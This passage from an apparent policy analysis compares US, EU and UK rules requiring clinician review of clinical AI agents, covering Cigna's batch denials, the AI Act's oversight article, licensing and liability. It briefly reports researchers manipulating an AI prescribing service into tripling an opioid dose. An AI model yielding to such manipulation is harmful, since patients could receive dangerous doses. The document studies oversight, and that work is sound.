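Penn LDI noted that the FDA had not commented publicly on the pilot, and Gerke said the agency had taken no enforcement action. In July, an FDA spokesperson told the Associated Press that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots and wanted to encourage innovation while keeping safety central to its decisions. Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission.

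A decision not to enforce a law does not make the conduct legal, and a future FDA could reverse that decision. Because the misbranding rule concerns dispensing, pharmacies that fill the prescriptions could face enforcement as well as the company.

### Laws that already require a person's decision

Prescriptions for controlled drugs such as opioids already have a mandatory review point. Under the Drug Enforcement Administration's rules on electronic prescribing (21 CFR part 1311), someone else may enter the details, but only the prescriber may sign. Signing requires two of three proofs of identity: a physical token, a biometric such as a fingerprint, or something the prescriber knows, such as a password. The screen must display the patient, drug, strength, quantity and directions. If anyone alters these after the prescriber has marked the prescription ready, the prescriber must review it again.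 One authentication can cover several prescriptions only if they are all for the same patient.

These rules provide much of what a review point for the potassium agent would need. The agent could not sign with a clinician's password alone, and a clinician could not approve orders for twenty patients with one click. Zikry mentions that in March, researchers manipulated an AI prescribing service into tripling an opioid dose. Where the federal rule applies, the prescriber must still sign such an order. But the rules exist mainly to prevent drug diversion, so they establish who signed an order, not how carefully they reviewed it. They also don't cover spironolactone, which isn't a controlled drug.

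California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from letting an AI tool deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A physician or another competent licensed professional must decide, after considering the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. Texas also requires a qualified human reviewer for such denials. Its insurance department can audit the algorithms insurers use, according to Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*. In June, the AMA adopted a policy against using autonomous or semiautonomous AI in place of physician review in coverage decisions, according to TechTarget's *AMA takes aim at AI prior auth*.

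The California and Texas rules apply only to denials, so an insurer can still approve requests automatically. This limits the number of reviews, and it is reasonable because patients are seldom harmed when an insurer wrongly agrees to pay. Clinical agents, however, can do harm both by changing a treatment and by leaving it alone. Halving the spironolactone may worsen heart failure, and continuing the full dose may let the potassium rise, so a legislator couldn't limit review to one kind of decision.

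Illinois went further in August 2025 with a law on AI in psychotherapy. A licensed therapist may use AI for administrative work, but has to review and approve any treatment plan or therapeutic recommendation the AI generates. The AI may not make therapeutic decisions by itself or conduct therapy with clients at all. The state's professional regulator can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation. Under a similar rule, the agent in the potassium example could draft a new dose for approval but couldn't discuss treatment with the patient, even under supervision. A ban is easier to enforce than a duty to review carefully, but it rules out uses that might help people who can't find a therapist.

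About 40 states have passed laws on how providers may use AI in clinical care, according to Holland & Knight, and they are moving in different directions. New York lawmakers proposed treating clinical AI like a doctor without a licence, while Texas, Wyoming and Utah are waiving rules for AI companies. Sheppard Mullin's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* notes that a presidential order of December 2025 directs federal agencies to look for state AI laws that hinder national policy and raises the possibility of challenging them in court. The order does not remove the states' authority over medical practice, but a state that adopts a strict review rule may have to defend that rule in court.

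### The Cigna denials

In 2023, when many states already required a doctor to review medical denials, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how Cigna, a large US health insurer, handled them. The company's software compared the diagnosis on each claim with the tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for it. Company doctors then signed off on the mismatches as denials in batches, without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said that submitting fifty denials took about ten seconds.

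At that rate, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time. They would take 10,000 hours at two minutes each, the shorter review time used earlier for the potassium agent. The time saved explains why a company would be tempted to have doctors sign denials without reviewing them.

Cigna disputed the account, saying the system sped up payment for routine tests and did not deny anyone care, because the reviews took place after treatment. Patients could still be left with the bill. The software was a simple matching program, not an AI agent. An agent could make the same shortcut more tempting, since it can write a plausible individual reason for every decision.

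California's law would make such a process harder to defend, because it requires the reviewer to consider the patient's own circumstances. But it sets no minimum review time, and a regulator has to see the logs to know that a doctor spent 1.2 seconds on a review. The right to audit is therefore at least as important as the wording of the duty.

Regulators can check whether a prescriber's signature reflects a real decision about the patient. In September 2026, the FDA sent a warning letter to a compounding pharmacy, which prepares its own versions of medicines. For some of these, a prescriber has to state why a particular patient needs something different from the approved drug. Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026) reports that some orders contained no such statement and others used identical wording, apparently chosen from a menu. The FDA also took the large volume of orders as a sign that the stated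 reasons were a pretext. The case did not involve AI, but a regulator could look for the same patterns in a clinic's approvals of an AI agent's actions.

### The European Union

Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act is the broadest oversight rule. It applies to "high-risk" systems, which include AI in medical devices that need assessment by an outside body. Under EU device law, most software that informs treatment decisions needs this assessment. Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override the system and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This requirement is close to the four conditions that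 van de Sande and colleagues proposed, but it doesn't explicitly mention time.

Article 14 requires oversight that matches the system's risks, autonomy and context, but it does not require anyone to approve each action. A developer could argue that sampled review is enough for the potassium agent. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, the same article generally forbids acting on a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it. The EU's legislators could therefore have written a mandatory review point for medicine too, but chose not to.

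The high-risk rules do not yet apply to medical devices. They were due to apply from 2 August 2027, but in 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone this to 2 August 2028. A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would move medical devices to a part of the Act where most of these requirements would no longer apply to them directly. Until the high-risk rules apply, hospitals and manufacturers mainly have to follow the existing device regulation, which requires manufacturers to control risks but doesn't list actions that a person must review first.

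EU data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that significantly affect them, with exceptions such as explicit consent. Under the data protection authorities' guidelines, a token human gesture does not count as involvement, and the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. If a clinician approved the potassium agent's orders the way Cigna's doctors approved denials, a patient could argue that the decision was effectively automated.

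### The United Kingdom

The UK has no equivalent of Article 14, but under the Human Medicines Regulations 2012, a prescription-only medicine normally needs a prescription signed by an authorised professional, such as a doctor, a dentist or a suitably qualified nurse or pharmacist. Running the later phases of Utah's pilot in the UK would therefore probably require a change in the law. The prescription requirement wouldn't cover every step of the potassium example, because the agent could tell a patient who already has the tablets to take half of one without anybody issuing a prescription.

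The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical software under rules from 2002, which let manufacturers of many lower-risk products declare compliance themselves. NHS safety standards also require developers and health organisations to assess the hazards of clinical software and appoint a clinician responsible for its safety. The standards let each organisation decide which actions need approval. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in it, and keeps tighter limits on such decisions when they use health data. In September 2025, the MHRA set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare.

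### Comparing the options

Lawmakers who want to go beyond these rules have several options, which address different problems. The AMA's framework is voluntary, but hospitals may use it as a template.

| Option | Who enforces it | What it would catch | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required signature for listed actions | Health departments and licensing boards, with the record system blocking release | Actions that nobody has approved | A clinician can sign without looking |
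| Device approval for a stated level of autonomy | The FDA | Products too inaccurate for the autonomy they claim | It can't check how each hospital staffs its reviews |
| Licensing of AI systems | State boards or a new agency | Systems that fail a competence test, or that perform badly later | A new version may behave differently from the one tested |
| Staged permission | A state AI office and the professional regulator | Common errors in early use | Rare, severe errors can go unseen |
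| Accreditation standards | Bodies that inspect hospitals | Hospitals without logs, trained reviewers or a way to pause the agent | Inspectors see policies more easily than habits |
| Liability | Courts | Harm that a patient can trace to someone | It works only after an injury |
| AMA framework | Nobody, unless a hospital or regulator adopts it | Agents with more authority than their evidence supports | It sets no thresholds or penalties |

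*A required signature* would extend the approach used for controlled drugs to other actions. A law could start with dose changes, which the pharmacy, nephrology and nursing proposals all reserve for a clinician. To avoid repeating the Cigna case, it could forbid batch approval across patients, require the screen to show the source data, and give a regulator access to the logs. A minimum review time would be much less useful, because a clinician can leave a screen open while doing something else. The law would also need a way to remove actions from the list of those requiring a signature. If trials established that clinicians' corrections did more harm than good for a certain action, a regulator could remove it fairly quickly, whereas amending a statute might take years.

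*Device approval* would test a product before patients depend on it. The FDA could authorise the potassium agent to prepare dose changes but not release them, then require new evidence before the company removed the signature requirement. This fits the discussion paper's two axes well. But an agent's errors depend partly on the local record system and how the hospital has set it up, which a national review can examine only in part. Requiring approval also offers little protection if the FDA doesn't enforce the requirement against products like Doctronic's.

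*Licensing* rests on the view that an AI that interviews patients and prescribes is more like a practitioner than a device. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, told the Associated Press that Utah had in effect given a medical licence to something that isn't human. He does not oppose AI prescribing but wants it to meet rigorous standards like those for doctors. He compares today to the early twentieth century, before medical schools and boards agreed on national benchmarks.

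A licence for an AI agent would have one advantage over a doctor's, because suspending it could stop every copy of the system at once. But unlike a doctor, an agent could change overnight after passing an examination, because the company can replace the model behind it. The licence would therefore have to name the version and the tasks it covers, which would make it similar to device approval.

Licensing also depends heavily on who writes the test. Lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services, many of them based on the Cicero Institute's model law. Some doctors want to prevent such licensing. *Resolution 1 (A-26)* (2026), a proposal submitted to the AMA, called for model legislation to stop the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling independent licences for AI "providers".

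Utah is trying *staged permission*. Holland & Knight note that its agreements don't lower the professional standard of care. Bressman thinks Utah should have demanded data on refills before the system went live. That criticism applies less to a first phase with full physician review than to a move into phase 2 without a numerical target. Running a shadow deployment before staged permission begins would address much of it.

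*Accreditation* could cover work that a national regulator doesn't see. *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (Price, 2026) divides oversight between central bodies, the hospital and the individual clinician, and accreditation could move some of the clinician's share to the hospital. The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published voluntary guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. If such guidance became a condition of accreditation, hospitals would take it seriously, because many rely on accreditation to qualify for Medicare payments. Inspectors might still miss perfunctory reviews. The Sydney nurses nearly always double-checked but hardly ever did so independently, and their paperwork would have looked excellent. Inspectors would need to see how many planted errors the reviewers caught.

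### The AMA's framework

The AMA released its framework for clinical AI agents on 13 October 2026. Kallur summarises its four questions in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*: what clinical function the AI performs, what evidence shows it can do this and what happens if it fails, what it may do and under whose oversight, and who is responsible for the outcome. The framework's central principle is that evidence must justify giving an AI clinical authority, and its performance must justify letting it keep that authority. A hospital should revisit the evidence and the AI's permitted authority as the technology changes.

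This is more open to autonomy than the AMA's usual insistence that AI should support doctors, because it allows oversight to decrease as the evidence improves. It is also close to the automation scope of practice that Liu and Liu propose. For the potassium agent, a hospital would need to answer the questions separately for the dose, the message and the closing of the task, since good evidence on one is of little use in judging the others.

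The framework sets no numerical threshold for sufficient evidence, so two hospitals could apply it conscientiously and reach opposite decisions about the same agent. Regulators could still build on it, for example by requiring hospitals to publish their answers before an agent changes any treatment.

### Who pays when the review fails?

Liability affects all the other options because it influences whether companies build safe agents and whether clinicians dare to disagree with them. The law on AI decisions is still unsettled. Sheppard Mullin suggests that Doctronic's malpractice insurance for its AI may influence how courts and regulators divide responsibility.

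According to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*, the AMA's delegates adopted a policy on 9 November 2026 to seek laws protecting physicians who choose not to use an AI tool or decline to follow its recommendation. The association also wants the vendor, manufacturer or distributor to be liable when a defective clinical AI product harms a patient.

The policy addresses a real problem. As Toro-Tobon and colleagues warned, a reviewer who fears being sued for overruling the software has a reason to approve its mistakes. But complete protection would go too far, because a doctor who cancels the potassium agent's correct order without opening the chart can injure the patient as badly as one who approves a wrong order. It would be better to protect only clinicians who looked at the evidence and recorded a reason for disagreeing.

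Moving liability to vendors would give them a stronger incentive to fix errors that reviewers tend to miss. The EU will do something similar for software placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Under its new product liability directive, a patient injured by such software will not have to prove that the developer was negligent, but will still have to prove that the software was defective and caused the injury. Courts can presume either in some complex cases.

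Most errors will probably not lead to a lawsuit under any of these rules. The Harvard Medical Practice Study, which examined 1984 records from New York hospitals, found that fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligence filed a malpractice claim. Patients harmed by an agent may be even less likely to sue if they never learn that software chose the dose. A requirement to keep logs and tell patients when an agent has changed their treatment would make liability more effective. Regulators could also use the logs to check whether anyone had read the chart before signing.
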